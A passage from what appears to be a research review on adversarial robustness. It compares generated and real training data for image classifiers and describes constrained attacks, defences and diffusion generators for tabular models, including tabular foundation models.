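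The starting weights also helped more than the generated images. The same transformer reached 48.06% when it started from random weights, 6.82 points below the version with both DINOv3's weights and generated images. Generated images had added 3.26 points to the DINOv3 version. This fits the cautious view well, because the larger gain came from real pictures, though they entered through the weights rather than the adversarial training set.

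ImageNet experiments have used far fewer generated images per real image than CIFAR-10 experiments, though. Four million generated images is about three for every real ImageNet photograph, while the best CIFAR-10 models used a thousand or more per real image. Matching that ratio on ImageNet would take well over a billion generated images, each many times larger than a CIFAR-10 image.

### How much more real data helps

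If real images are better, one would like to know how much robustness another ten million of them would bring. The broadest recent evidence is in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, which compares 36 vision models whose training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included coloured geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. Their success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change, followed a logarithmic curve:

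success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

Each tenfold increase in data therefore lowers the success rate by about three points. It falls from roughly 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion. This probably overstates the effect of data, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and a tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of 13.4 points. The choice of images also mattered a great deal. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection, and models trained on about 155 times as much web data did not quite match it.

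These attacks didn't limit the size of the change or use knowledge of the model's internals, so the curve can't be applied to the 8/255 threat model. But it is consistent with what researchers found when they added web images to CIFAR-10, where adding more stopped helping somewhere between half a million and a million images.

A smaller result supports the same conclusion. *Expanding the Role* includes a method that also trains the classifier on a diffusion model's activations. With activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on a vast web collection, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 63.35% to 63.60%. It rose to 64.09% with activations from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 photographs. Real data from outside the benchmark helps when it covers the same things as the benchmark, as ImageNet does for TinyImageNet, but a large amount of loosely related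 data can help less than a small amount of closely related data.

### A predicted ceiling

The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues are the most detailed attempt to estimate how much generated images could help on CIFAR-10. In their formula, E is the minimum loss, and B sets how much additional images can lower the loss. To fit the formula, they trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on seven collections of generated images of differing quality. Five of the collections came from the same diffusion model, run for 5 to 20 denoising steps. These classifiers trained only on generated images and saw nearly every image just once, so the fit reflects the value of new images rather than repeated ones.

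They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as an image-recognition network represents them. Lower is closer, and the collections ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. FID enters the formula in two places:

E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16
B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

Worse images raise the floor. They also make B smaller, which means there is less to gain from adding more of them. At an FID of 14.26, B is less than half its value for perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues set the two exponents using three of the collections, and the formula then predicted the results on two held-out collections. It fitted the worst collection poorly, so they also built a more complicated version in which networks overfit sooner on bad images.

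To turn loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss. An FID of zero leaves a loss of 0.48 and hence a ceiling of about 90%. For the best generator they had, with an FID of 1.65, the floor is 0.56 and the same line gives about 84%. The more complicated formula puts the two ceilings lower, at roughly 87% and 79%. (The accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, which is about a point more lenient than AutoAttack.)

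The gap between the two ceilings, six to eight points, is the closest available estimate of what is lost by using generated images instead of an unlimited supply of real ones. The estimate depends on a long extrapolation and on treating an FID of zero as equivalent to fresh photographs. Researchers usually compute FID against the training set, as Wang and colleagues did, so a generator that copied the training set would also score zero, even though its images would add nothing.

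In practice, computing power would limit progress long before either ceiling did. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is hundreds of millions of times what their record model needed, and would take around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available in 2024.

The remaining ten points seem to have little to do with generated data. AutoAttack fooled their record model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team tried to classify the altered pictures. On average, they classified about 64% correctly, 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming people would also correctly classify every image the model got right, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

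Some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 to be invalid, using answers from the three people and from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can classify pictures. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced what looked like a clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out all the invalid pictures raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

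The match at 90% is suggestive, but three colleagues are a small sample. The attack searched only for changes that fool the network, so human accuracy could be lower under an equally thorough search for changes that fool people. If attacks do alter some pictures so much that their original labels no longer apply, the same ceiling applies to classifiers trained on real photographs.

Since 2024 the record has risen only slowly. The transformer that reached 74.97% in 2025 trained on images from 2023, so better generated images did not contribute to that improvement. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their laws only to WideResNets and suggested testing transformers, whose ceiling could be different. *Expanding the Role* also questions whether image quality is the main reason generated images help. If it isn't, any forecast based on FID would be weaker.

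### Whether similarity to the test set inflates the scores

A more serious challenge to the CIFAR-10 results is that they may be partly an artefact of the benchmark. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared generated training images with the test images by their features, the numerical descriptions a neural network computes from an image, rather than pixel by pixel. The large generated sets contained images much more similar to the test images than any in the original training set. Robustness improved most on the test images with the closest matches.

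Pan and colleagues then trained models on only the generated images most similar to the test images. As little as 1% of a generated set made models about as robust as the full set did. They conclude that the models are in effect training on near-duplicates of the test images, and that RobustBench may overestimate their robustness on other images.

The best reply is that the generator never saw the test images. Given the 50,000 training photographs, its samples are statistically independent of the test set, so by the information argument they can't contain any information about the test images beyond what is in those photographs. Close matches appear because 50 million samples cover the space of possible pictures a thousand times more densely than 50,000 do. Fifty million new photographs of the same ten classes would also include close matches, and most people would call the result good generalisation.

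Selecting the best 1% is different because it requires looking at the test images, which gives a classifier trained on that selection an advantage that no model on the leaderboard had. The size of the selection also matters, because 1% of 50 million is 500,000 images, and Wang and colleagues came within two points of their 50-million-image result with 500,000 images that had not been matched to the test set.

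Similarity to test images may also be a proxy for realism. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million generated images into ten groups by how easily a classifier could tell them from real ones. Networks trained on the original photographs plus the most realistic group had up to four points more robust accuracy than those trained on the least realistic. Generated images close to particular test images are probably realistic in this sense, which would be enough to make them useful.

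The generator could have reproduced a test picture indirectly, by copying a near-duplicate of it in the training set. CIFAR-10's training and test photographs include near-duplicates of each other, such as the same picture cropped or recoloured. *Watertight Data Splits* (2025), a research poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a new version of the dataset that replaces more of them. But a classifier trained on the original photographs also learns from these near-duplicates, so they would inflate every score to some extent.

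Pan and colleagues' broader worry, that the scores may not carry over to other pictures, is harder to dismiss. *OODRobustBench* tests 706 robust models on unfamiliar kinds of images and attacks, and finds that their robustness drops severely. It also finds that models with higher scores on the usual test set do better on the unfamiliar ones, roughly along a straight line. If near-duplicates accounted for most of the recent progress, models trained on generated images should fall below that line. The overall correlation makes a large effect of this kind less likely, but it includes models trained in many different ways and could hide a moderate one. A sharper test would remove the generated images closest to the test set, retrain, and compare the drop in robust accuracy with the drop from removing the same number at random.

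## The view that tables are different in kind from images

Researchers arguing over CIFAR-10 all assume that a generated or altered picture is still a picture. A photograph of a frog remains valid if a few pixels are slightly wrong, but a single slightly wrong cell can turn a row of a table into a loan or a network connection that could never exist. Researchers who stress this difference expect methods from image research to fail on tables, or at least to mislead, unless someone rebuilds them around the rules of each table. One group at the University of Luxembourg did much of the experimental work behind this view, some of it with a bank, BGL BNP Paribas.

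### Columns without a common scale or order

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object, so shuffling the pixels destroys the picture. Convolutional networks are built to exploit this arrangement. A table's columns have no meaningful order, so swapping the income and age columns doesn't change what the table records.

The columns also differ in type. In a table of loans, the amount may be any number of dollars, but the term can only be 36 or 60 months. Adding a dollar to the amount makes no practical difference, while adding a month to the term produces a loan the lender doesn't offer. Measuring the distance between two rows requires choosing how much a dollar counts against a month, and the data don't determine that choice.

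Tables can have very different columns. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a phishing dataset of 11,430 web addresses with 63 columns, a botnet dataset of 198,128 network records with 756 columns, and a malware dataset of 17,584 files with 24,222 columns. (A botnet is a group of hijacked computers under one person's control.) A generator trained on ImageNet could help a TinyImageNet classifier because both collections hold photographs of the same things. A generator trained on loans can't help in the same way with network traffic, because the two tables have no columns in common.

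In TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022), Maxime Cordy, a member of the Luxembourg group, made a similar point about attacks. All data become numbers before they reach a model, so the same search method can in principle work on any kind of data. But the rules that make a row valid "remain bounded to the considered domain", and someone has to write them again for each new table.

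### Domain constraints

A domain constraint is a rule that every valid row must satisfy. *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024) traces these rules to two sources. Some come from the real object the row describes, such as the rule that a bank transaction must have a positive amount. Others come from the way engineers compute the columns. If one column holds a customer's smallest transaction and another holds the average, the smallest can't exceed the average.

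Constraints also differ in mathematical form, which affects how hard they are for an attack to satisfy. A linear constraint compares weighted sums of columns. In the phishing dataset, for example, the hostname can't be longer than the whole URL. In the credit dataset, which contains loans from the American company Lending Club, a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

A conditional constraint applies only when some condition holds. For example, if a web address contains "http", it must also contain at least one slash. The phishing dataset has seven linear constraints and seven conditional ones.

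A non-linear constraint multiplies or divides columns by one another, or raises them to powers. The credit dataset has seven, along with three linear ones. The monthly payment on a loan is a good example. For a loan of amount P at a monthly interest rate r, repaid in n equal instalments,

instalment = P · r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month therefore has an instalment of about 332.14. Suppose an attack lowers the amount to 9,500 and leaves the other cells alone, as an attack on an image might darken one pixel. The instalment should now be about 315.54, but the row still contains 332.14. No loan on those terms exists, and a lender's software could detect the error with one line of arithmetic. To make the row valid again, the attack must also lower the instalment or raise the interest rate, which borrowers don't set, to about 1.3% a month.

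The same arithmetic applies to generated data. A generator that makes every pixel 1% too bright still produces usable photographs. One that makes every instalment 1% too high produces no valid loans at all, even before an attack begins. (How often real generators make such mistakes is a matter of measurement.)

### What an attacker can change

The usual threat model for images, every point within ε of the original, is called a norm ball. For tables, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, add a condition:

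S(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω }

Here x is the original row, δ is the change, and Ω is the full set of constraints. The constraints include the rules between columns, the permitted range and type of each column, and a list of columns the attacker can't alter.

The extra condition can exclude nearly every point in the ball. An equality such as the instalment rule confines valid loans to a surface, so a point picked at random from the ball has essentially no chance of satisfying it. Inequalities are easier to satisfy. If a hostname is 40 characters shorter than its URL, it will still be shorter after a small change to either length.

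PGD adjusts each column separately, so it has no way to stay on such a surface. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) found that none of the rows PGD produced from botnet and malware data satisfied the constraints.

An attacker can't change some columns at all. In the credit dataset, Lending Club controls 19 columns that a borrower can't edit. In the botnet dataset, an attacker can change 432 of the 756 columns, but only in certain directions. For example, the number of connections can be increased but not decreased. A bank may also compute extra columns from a customer's application before the model receives it. The customer can't see these columns, so changing one visible answer may alter several hidden values or create an inconsistency that makes the bank's software quarantine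 the application.

Attackers usually have a reason to cause only one kind of mistake. The operator of a phishing site wants the detector to label it legitimate, and nobody gains by having an honest site labelled as phishing. Simonetto and colleagues therefore attack only phishing addresses, botnet traffic, loans that borrowers failed to repay, and records of intensive-care patients who died. The intensive-care dataset has no obvious attacker, so it works better as a stress test than as a security scenario.

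It is also unclear what counts as a small change. Human eyesight roughly justifies the limit of 8/255 for images, but a loan officer might check a stated income carefully and never look at the number of open accounts. Simonetto and colleagues use Euclidean distance with ε = 0.5 for every dataset, and note that nobody has tested the proposed alternatives against human judgment. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) avoids fixing a limit in advance by defining the attack as the smallest change that satisfies the constraints and flips the label.

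### How a constrained attack works

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) introduced an attack that adds the constraints to the loss that PGD tries to increase. That attack rarely succeeded, while a genetic search from the same project succeeded often but was slow. Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines an improved gradient search with that genetic search.

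1. Turn each constraint into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows as the row moves away from it. For open accounts, the penalty is max(0, open − total). For the loan term, it is the distance to 36 or 60, whichever is nearer. For an equality, it is the gap between the two sides, which is about 16.6 for the altered loan above if the columns are in dollars.
2. Run the gradient search, a version of PGD that increases the classifier's loss minus the total penalty. It runs once from the original row and once from a random point nearby, and it halves its step size when progress stalls.
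3. After each step, repair any equality that gives one column in terms of others. For the altered loan, the repair replaces 332.14 with 315.54.
4. If the gradient search fails on a row, run the genetic search. It keeps a population of altered rows, combines and mutates them for 100 generations, and retains those that come closest to fooling the classifier with a small change and few broken rules. This search doesn't use gradients.
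5. Count a success only if the final row satisfies every constraint, lies within ε and receives the wrong label. In all other cases, count the classifier as correct.

The improvements to the gradient search made it much more effective. On the phishing dataset, TabTransformer, a transformer designed for tables, classified 93.6% of the phishing addresses correctly before any attack. The older gradient attack reduced this only to 91.9%, while the new gradient search reduced it to 10.9%. The full attack, CAA, which combines the gradient search with a genetic search, reduced it to 8.9%. The gradient search took about one second, the genetic search alone took 75 seconds, and CAA took 17. On the credit dataset, CAA reduced the accuracy of a network called RLN from 68.3% to zero.

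The botnet dataset, with its 360 constraints, was much harder to attack. The gradient search found no valid adversarial rows for any of the five networks tested. The genetic search reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero and VIME's from 95.1% to 40.8%, but left RLN's at 94.0%. When Simonetto and colleagues gave the genetic search 1,000 generations, it reduced both RLN and VIME to zero, while TabTransformer and STG still resisted the attack.

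The fifth step counts every invalid row in the classifier's favour, so a search that often fails to satisfy the constraints makes the classifier look robust. High robust accuracy on a heavily constrained table may therefore mean only that the search was too short. Leaving out the constraints would cause the opposite error, because impossible rows would count as successful attacks.

### Whether impossible rows can still train a robust model

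The structural argument is strong for measuring robustness but weaker for training. The norm ball contains every valid row within distance ε, so a classifier with low worst-case loss over the ball must also have low loss on the valid rows inside it. Training on impossible rows may waste effort and reduce clean accuracy, but it could still protect against real attacks. It would also be much faster. In the malware experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while the realistic attack took 45.3 seconds.

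Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this objection in three domains. In each, they trained one classifier on realistic adversarial examples and another on unrealistic ones, then measured the robust accuracy of both under a realistic attack.

For text, the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack swaps characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". For botnet traffic, the realistic attack, FENCE, adjusts related columns together so that the constraints always hold. For malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, edits the program file itself and runs the result in a sandbox to check that it still works. The unrealistic attack for both botnets and malware is PGD.

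| Domain | Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Rotten Tomatoes | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Text | Tweet Offensive | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Text | AG News | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet | Neris | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet | Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet | Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
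| Malware | Windows programs | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

The botnet results contradict the strongest version of the structural view. None of the PGD rows could have occurred in real traffic, yet training on them protected the detector completely against FENCE. PGD training also reduced ordinary performance less than FENCE training did. On Virut, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic, fell from 79.96% to 78.75% with PGD training and to 71.91% with FENCE training.

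Unrealistic examples gave only partial protection in the text experiments and almost none for malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues then trained for four times as many epochs on text and used four times as many malware examples, but saw no further gain.

To explain the differences, they compared the attacks' changes. One measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity between PGD and FENCE was between 0.88 and 0.97 on the botnet datasets, and both made their largest change to the same column, the number of bytes sent from port 443. The similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39 on malware.

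Direction can't be the whole explanation, because the two text attacks scored about 0.9 and the protection was still partial. The synonym attack reached a wider range of examples, including many that the character swaps didn't come close to reaching.

The malware attacks also changed files by very different amounts. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance each attack moved a file by the distance to the nearest harmless file that the classifier recognised. The average was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED. The argument from the norm ball doesn't cover changes as large as AIMED's, which lie far outside any ball that PGD searched.

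Another malware result suggests that invalid rows were not the main problem. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained on examples from the genetic search that CAA later adopted, all of which satisfied the listed constraints. Robust accuracy was 75.75%, slightly below that of the undefended model. Satisfying the constraints was necessary but not sufficient for a working program, and the changes in the valid rows were no closer in direction to AIMED's changes than those in the PGD rows were.

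The malware comparison was also less favourable to PGD than the botnet one. The malware classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees with no gradients for PGD to follow, so the PGD examples came from a separate neural network. Dyrmishi and colleagues generated these examples once and retrained the forest on them, whereas the botnet detectors faced new attacks throughout training.

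Simonetto and colleagues later ran a broader test on tables. They trained five networks on each of four datasets with ordinary PGD, then attacked them with CAA. Each cell below gives robust accuracy with standard training, then with adversarial training.

| Network | Phishing | Credit | Botnet | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% |
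| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 94.0% → 97.1% | 60.9% → 66.6% |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 40.8% → 94.0% | 50.3% → 52.1% |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 95.3% → 95.1% | 63.8% → 45.2% |
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 5.3% → 58.4% |

Robust accuracy rose by more than one point in 14 of the 20 cases, sometimes by over 50 points, so training on unrealistic changes often protects against constrained attacks on tables. The size of the benefit is hard to predict, however. VIME gained 53 points on the botnet dataset but less than two on the intensive-care dataset.

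Some of these figures can be misleading because they cover only the class under attack. A detector that labelled every address as phishing, for example, would score 100%. TabNet's accuracy on unaltered intensive-care rows rose from 79.8% to 98.4% after adversarial training, so part of its gain in robustness may come from predicting death more often. On the credit dataset, its accuracy on unaltered rows instead fell from 67.4% to zero, which means it labelled every bad loan in the test as good.

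Constraints alone can't explain that failure, because TabTransformer and RLN were trained on the same loans under the same constraints, and each gained more than 60 points.

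## The view that better generators will close the gap for tables

A more optimistic view is that the problem lies in the generators researchers have tried on tables so far. Tabular Bench, the main benchmark for robustness on tables, includes rows that Simonetto and colleagues generated with three GANs (WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN), a variational autoencoder (TVAE), and GOGGLE, which represents the relations between columns as a graph. They tested no diffusion model, although one for tables had existed since 2022.

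Results on images suggest that the quality of the generator matters. When Gowal and colleagues added samples from BigGAN, a GAN, to CIFAR-10 in 2021, robust accuracy rose only from about 54.44% to 55.99%. With samples from a diffusion model, the same network reached 60.73%. The BigGAN result alone would have suggested that generated images hardly help, and on this view, research on tables has only reached about the same stage.

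### How a diffusion model generates a row

Diffusion models for images add Gaussian noise to pixel values. That makes no sense for a column like employment status, because there is nothing halfway between "retired" and "self-employed". *TabDDPM* (Kotelnikov et al., 2022) therefore uses a different kind of noise for each type of column.

For numerical columns, TabDDPM first rescales the values so that they follow a bell curve, then adds Gaussian noise as an image model would. For categorical columns, the noise consists of random replacement. If a column has K categories and a is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise builds up, then at any stage

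chance that the cell shows its original category = a + (1 − a)/K
chance that it shows any other given category = (1 − a)/K

Lending Club offers two loan terms, so K is 2. When a has fallen to 0.5, a 36-month loan has a 75% chance of still showing 36 months and a 25% chance of showing 60. By the end, both terms are equally likely, whatever the original term was.

One network learns to undo both kinds of noise. It predicts the noise in the numerical cells and the original category in the categorical cells. To generate a row, TabDDPM starts with random numbers and categories and removes the noise step by step, in up to 1,000 steps. It always picks a category from the column's list, so if the loan term is a categorical column without a 37-month option, it can't generate a 37-month loan.

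Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space*, avoided categorical noise by using a variational autoencoder to turn each whole row into a list of continuous numbers. In their model, TabSyn, an ordinary diffusion model learns to generate such lists, and the decoder turns each one back into a row. TabSyn needs fewer than 20 denoising steps.

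*TabDiff* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works on the original columns again. It replaces categories with a blank marker instead of random categories, and it learns how fast to add noise to each column. Normally, a category would stay fixed once the model had filled it in, so TabDiff adds a little noise back at every step to let the model correct earlier mistakes. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) still counts TabSyn and TabDiff among the strongest generators for tables.

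### How much better the rows are

Zhang and colleagues compared TabSyn with older generators on six public tables. They measured how much the generated data differed from the real data in the distribution of each column and the correlation between each pair of columns. They also trained XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, on a synthetic table as large as the real one and tested it on real rows.

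The averages below exclude one table of news articles, on which TabDDPM failed completely. The average AUC (area under the ROC curve) covers the four remaining classification tables.

| Training rows | Error in single columns | Error in pairs of columns | AUC on real rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | – | 0.892 |
| CTGAN | 17.2% | 18.0% | 0.828 |
| TVAE | 15.3% | 15.2% | 0.840 |
| GOGGLE | 15.0% | 29.3% | 0.669 |
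| SMOTE | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0.871 |
| TabDDPM | 1.7% | 3.8% | 0.880 |
| TabSyn | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.884 |

Tabular Bench includes CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE, and TabSyn's errors are at most about a tenth of theirs. Replacing real rows with CTGAN's lowers XGBoost's AUC by 0.064, compared with 0.008 for TabSyn's. Shi and colleagues report a further improvement with TabDiff, whose error on pairs of columns is up to 22.5% lower than the best earlier model's.

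SMOTE, a method from 2002 that uses no neural network, makes a new row by picking a point between a real row and one of its neighbours. In the experiments of Kotelnikov and colleagues, a carefully tuned tree-based model did better with TabDDPM's rows on eight tables, better with SMOTE's on seven, and equally well with both on one. SMOTE's rows lie very close to real ones, so they are a poor choice for private data and may add little variety. But a method from long before diffusion models could already score well on these measures, so the GANs' weakness can't be the whole reason progress on tables has been slow.

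Tabular Bench has a similarly puzzling result. Its simplest augmentation combines half the columns of one row with half the columns of another row of the same class. This must break many relations between columns, yet the augmentation was the best choice in seven of 20 cases.

Kotelnikov and colleagues also show that generated rows can easily look better than they are. On a census table called Adult, simple classifiers scored slightly higher when trained on TabDDPM's rows than on real ones (0.758 against 0.750, on a measure that combines precision and recall). A tuned tree-based model scored higher with the real rows (0.815 against 0.795). Generated rows beat real ones only for models that made poor use of their data. This leaves some hope for robustness, because adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 also made poor use of their data.

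None of these measures checks the domain constraints. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) points out that tabular diffusion models mostly learn statistical regularities, while the validity of a row often depends on what the columns mean and on rules that connect them. A generator that got every loan's instalment slightly wrong could still score well on all of them. (Software can repair some errors of this kind after generation.)

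The obvious experiment is to repeat Tabular Bench with TabSyn or TabDiff. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that trains a tabular classifier adversarially on rows from a diffusion model. An earlier study may exist, since the search did not cover older papers, but for now the case for better generators rests on indirect evidence.

### What models learn from invented tables

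Some of that evidence comes from tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained once on a huge number of tables. They can then classify the rows of a new table without further changes to their weights. The user supplies some labelled rows, called the context, together with the rows to classify, and the model predicts the missing labels. This is called in-context learning, and TabPFN is the best-known tabular foundation model.

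Most of these models learn from synthetic tables alone. Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026), in *RAD-TFM*, describe a common way to make them. For each table, a program picks some settings at random, such as the share of categorical columns, and builds a new small neural network with random weights. It then passes random numbers through the network to produce the table's columns and labels. The foundation model is given the table with some labels hidden and learns to fill them in. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that one such model, TabFM, was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets.

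Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the newest version ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. Tuned conventional networks still do best on very large tables and on tasks where the test rows come from a later period or from a group missing from the training data.

Training on synthetic tables, even ones that imitate nothing real, can greatly improve a model's ability to learn from tables in general. When TabPFN classifies loans, all its information about those particular loans comes from the real rows in its context. A generator meant to extend one lender's records has a harder job, because it has to represent that lender's loans accurately.

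### Steering the generator towards difficult tables

RAD-TFM, short for "Robust and Domain-Adapted Tabular Foundation Models", is a method for continuing the training of a tabular foundation model. It uses an adversary that adjusts the settings of the program that generates the tables, searching for settings whose tables the model handles badly. The adversary does not alter individual rows, although the method's name suggests a defence against attacks.

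A high loss would be a poor guide for that search, since a table with random labels gives every model a high loss and teaches nothing. Peroni and colleagues use the optimality gap, which is the model's loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve on the same data. Nobody can compute that lowest loss in general, so they substitute the best result from a set of conventional models:

estimated gap = loss of the foundation model − lowest loss among the conventional models

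The conventional models can't beat the best possible predictor, so on average the estimate never exceeds the true gap. If the estimate is positive, the model has room to improve.

Training alternates between two stages.

1. Freeze the foundation model and try 100 settings of the program. For each setting, generate 20 tables and estimate the average gap.
2. Train the foundation model on 1,000 to 3,000 new tables, choosing setting i with a probability proportional to pᵢ · exp(η · gapᵢ). Then return to the first stage.

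Here pᵢ is how often setting i would occur if the program only had to produce tables resembling real ones from the chosen field, such as healthcare or engineering. The number η controls how strongly training favours difficult tables. A limit on how far the mixture may differ from the realistic one determines η.

The published gains look larger than they are. On TabPertNet, a collection of 70 real tables, the normalised AUC of an older TabPFN rose from 0.731 to 0.849. This metric gives the worst model on each table 0 and the best 1, so it magnifies small differences. Ordinary AUC rose from 0.802 to 0.819 on TabPertNet, and by only 0.004 on TabArena. Over 236 tables, favouring difficult tables and matching real ones each added about 0.004, and together they added 0.007.

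For comparison, Peroni and colleagues gave the same model a similar amount of extra training on real tables. After 30,000 tables, counting repeats, its AUC on TabArena had fallen by 0.084. Few good real tables are available, so the model had probably begun to memorise them, much as image classifiers memorise their training data in robust overfitting.

None of these results measure resistance to an attacker, because the test rows were unaltered. A model can do well on many kinds of table and still get a row wrong after a small change to it. RAD-TFM supports the narrower claim that choosing which synthetic tables a model trains on can help. The benefit also depends on what kinds of tables the program can generate. On foreign-exchange data, where the order of events matters, the method didn't help until Peroni and colleagues added a generator that could produce patterns over time.

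### Attacks on tabular foundation models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether learning from so many synthetic tables also makes a model robust. They attacked TabPFNv2 and a similar model, TabICL, on the credit, phishing and intensive-care datasets, using the constrained attack CAA at the usual limit of 0.5. The attacker knew the model's weights and its context, which held at most 10,000 rows. As in the group's earlier work, robust accuracy is measured only on the class an attacker would want to disguise.

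Neither TabPFNv2 nor XGBoost was robust. On the phishing data, TabPFNv2 recognised 97.1% of the unaltered phishing addresses but only 25.2% of the altered ones. On the credit data, its score fell from 59.7% to 9.0%. XGBoost, which was not trained on synthetic tables, fell to 16.3% and 10.3% on the same two datasets. STG, the most robust conventional network, still scored 56.9% and 52.6% without any adversarial training.

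Even these figures may overstate the foundation models' robustness. The main results used 100 generations of CAA's genetic search, and when Djilani and colleagues raised the number from 50 to 200, robust accuracy on the phishing data more than halved. A larger context made little difference in most cases, so the limit of 10,000 rows probably doesn't explain the models' low robustness.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports more favorable results for TabPFN. In tests on 49 datasets, TabPFN's average score stayed above XGBoost's under all eight kinds of disturbance. But these disturbances were not constrained attacks, and TabPFN was already 0.026 ahead on undisturbed data, which accounts for much of its lead under disturbance.

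On the optimistic view, the attack results are a serious setback only for those who expected synthetic tables to provide robustness by themselves. Research on images gave no reason to expect this, since even Carmon and colleagues' extra real photographs brought no robustness without adversarial training. TabPFN was also pretrained without attacks, so its weakness is little evidence of what synthetic tables could do in adversarial training.

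### Adversarial in-context learning

Adversarial training normally changes a model's weights. With a foundation model, the defender can also change the context, an approach Djilani and colleagues call adversarial in-context learning.

1. Divide the labelled rows of the context into five parts, and choose which rows the procedure may alter.
2. Use four parts as the context and attack the chosen rows in the fifth, moving each by at most 0.3 from its original values.
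3. Put the altered rows back in place of the originals, with their correct labels.
4. Do the same for the next part. The context now contains some altered rows, so the attack has to find changes that work in spite of them.
5. After all five parts, divide the rows differently and start again, for up to 20 rounds. Each new attack begins from the original row, so the changes never accumulate beyond the limit.

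The model keeps its original weights, and its context is full of difficult examples. The table compares this with adversarial fine-tuning, which updates the weights instead of the context. Both defences used CAA during training, and every figure is robust accuracy under CAA.

| Model | Defence | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | None | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2 | Fine-tuning | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
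| TabPFNv2 | In-context | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| TabICL | None | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL | Fine-tuning | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
| TabICL | In-context | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |
| Best conventional network | Adversarial training | 69.9% | 91.8% | 66.6% |

Changing the context helped far more than changing the weights, and accuracy on unaltered rows of the attacked class hardly changed. The comparison may understate what fine-tuning can do, because its learning rate was a tenth of the one Peroni and colleagues used for the same model. The attack used in the defence also mattered. With only CAA's faster gradient search, TabPFNv2 reached 25.9% on the phishing data, barely more than with no defence.

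The best conventional network beat both foundation models on every dataset, by 12 to 29 points. However, a different network was best on each dataset, and some conventional networks collapsed under adversarial training, as TabNet did on the credit data, while the foundation models never did.

Djilani and colleagues altered real rows for these contexts and didn't try generated ones. The context had room for only 10,000 rows, so each generated row would have displaced a real one. Pretraining has no such limit, so a more natural test would be to attack the synthetic tables while the model is learning from them. Relying on the context also carries a risk. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies an attacker who alters nothing and only chooses which genuine, correctly labelled rows go into the context.

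### Whether discrete data are the obstacle

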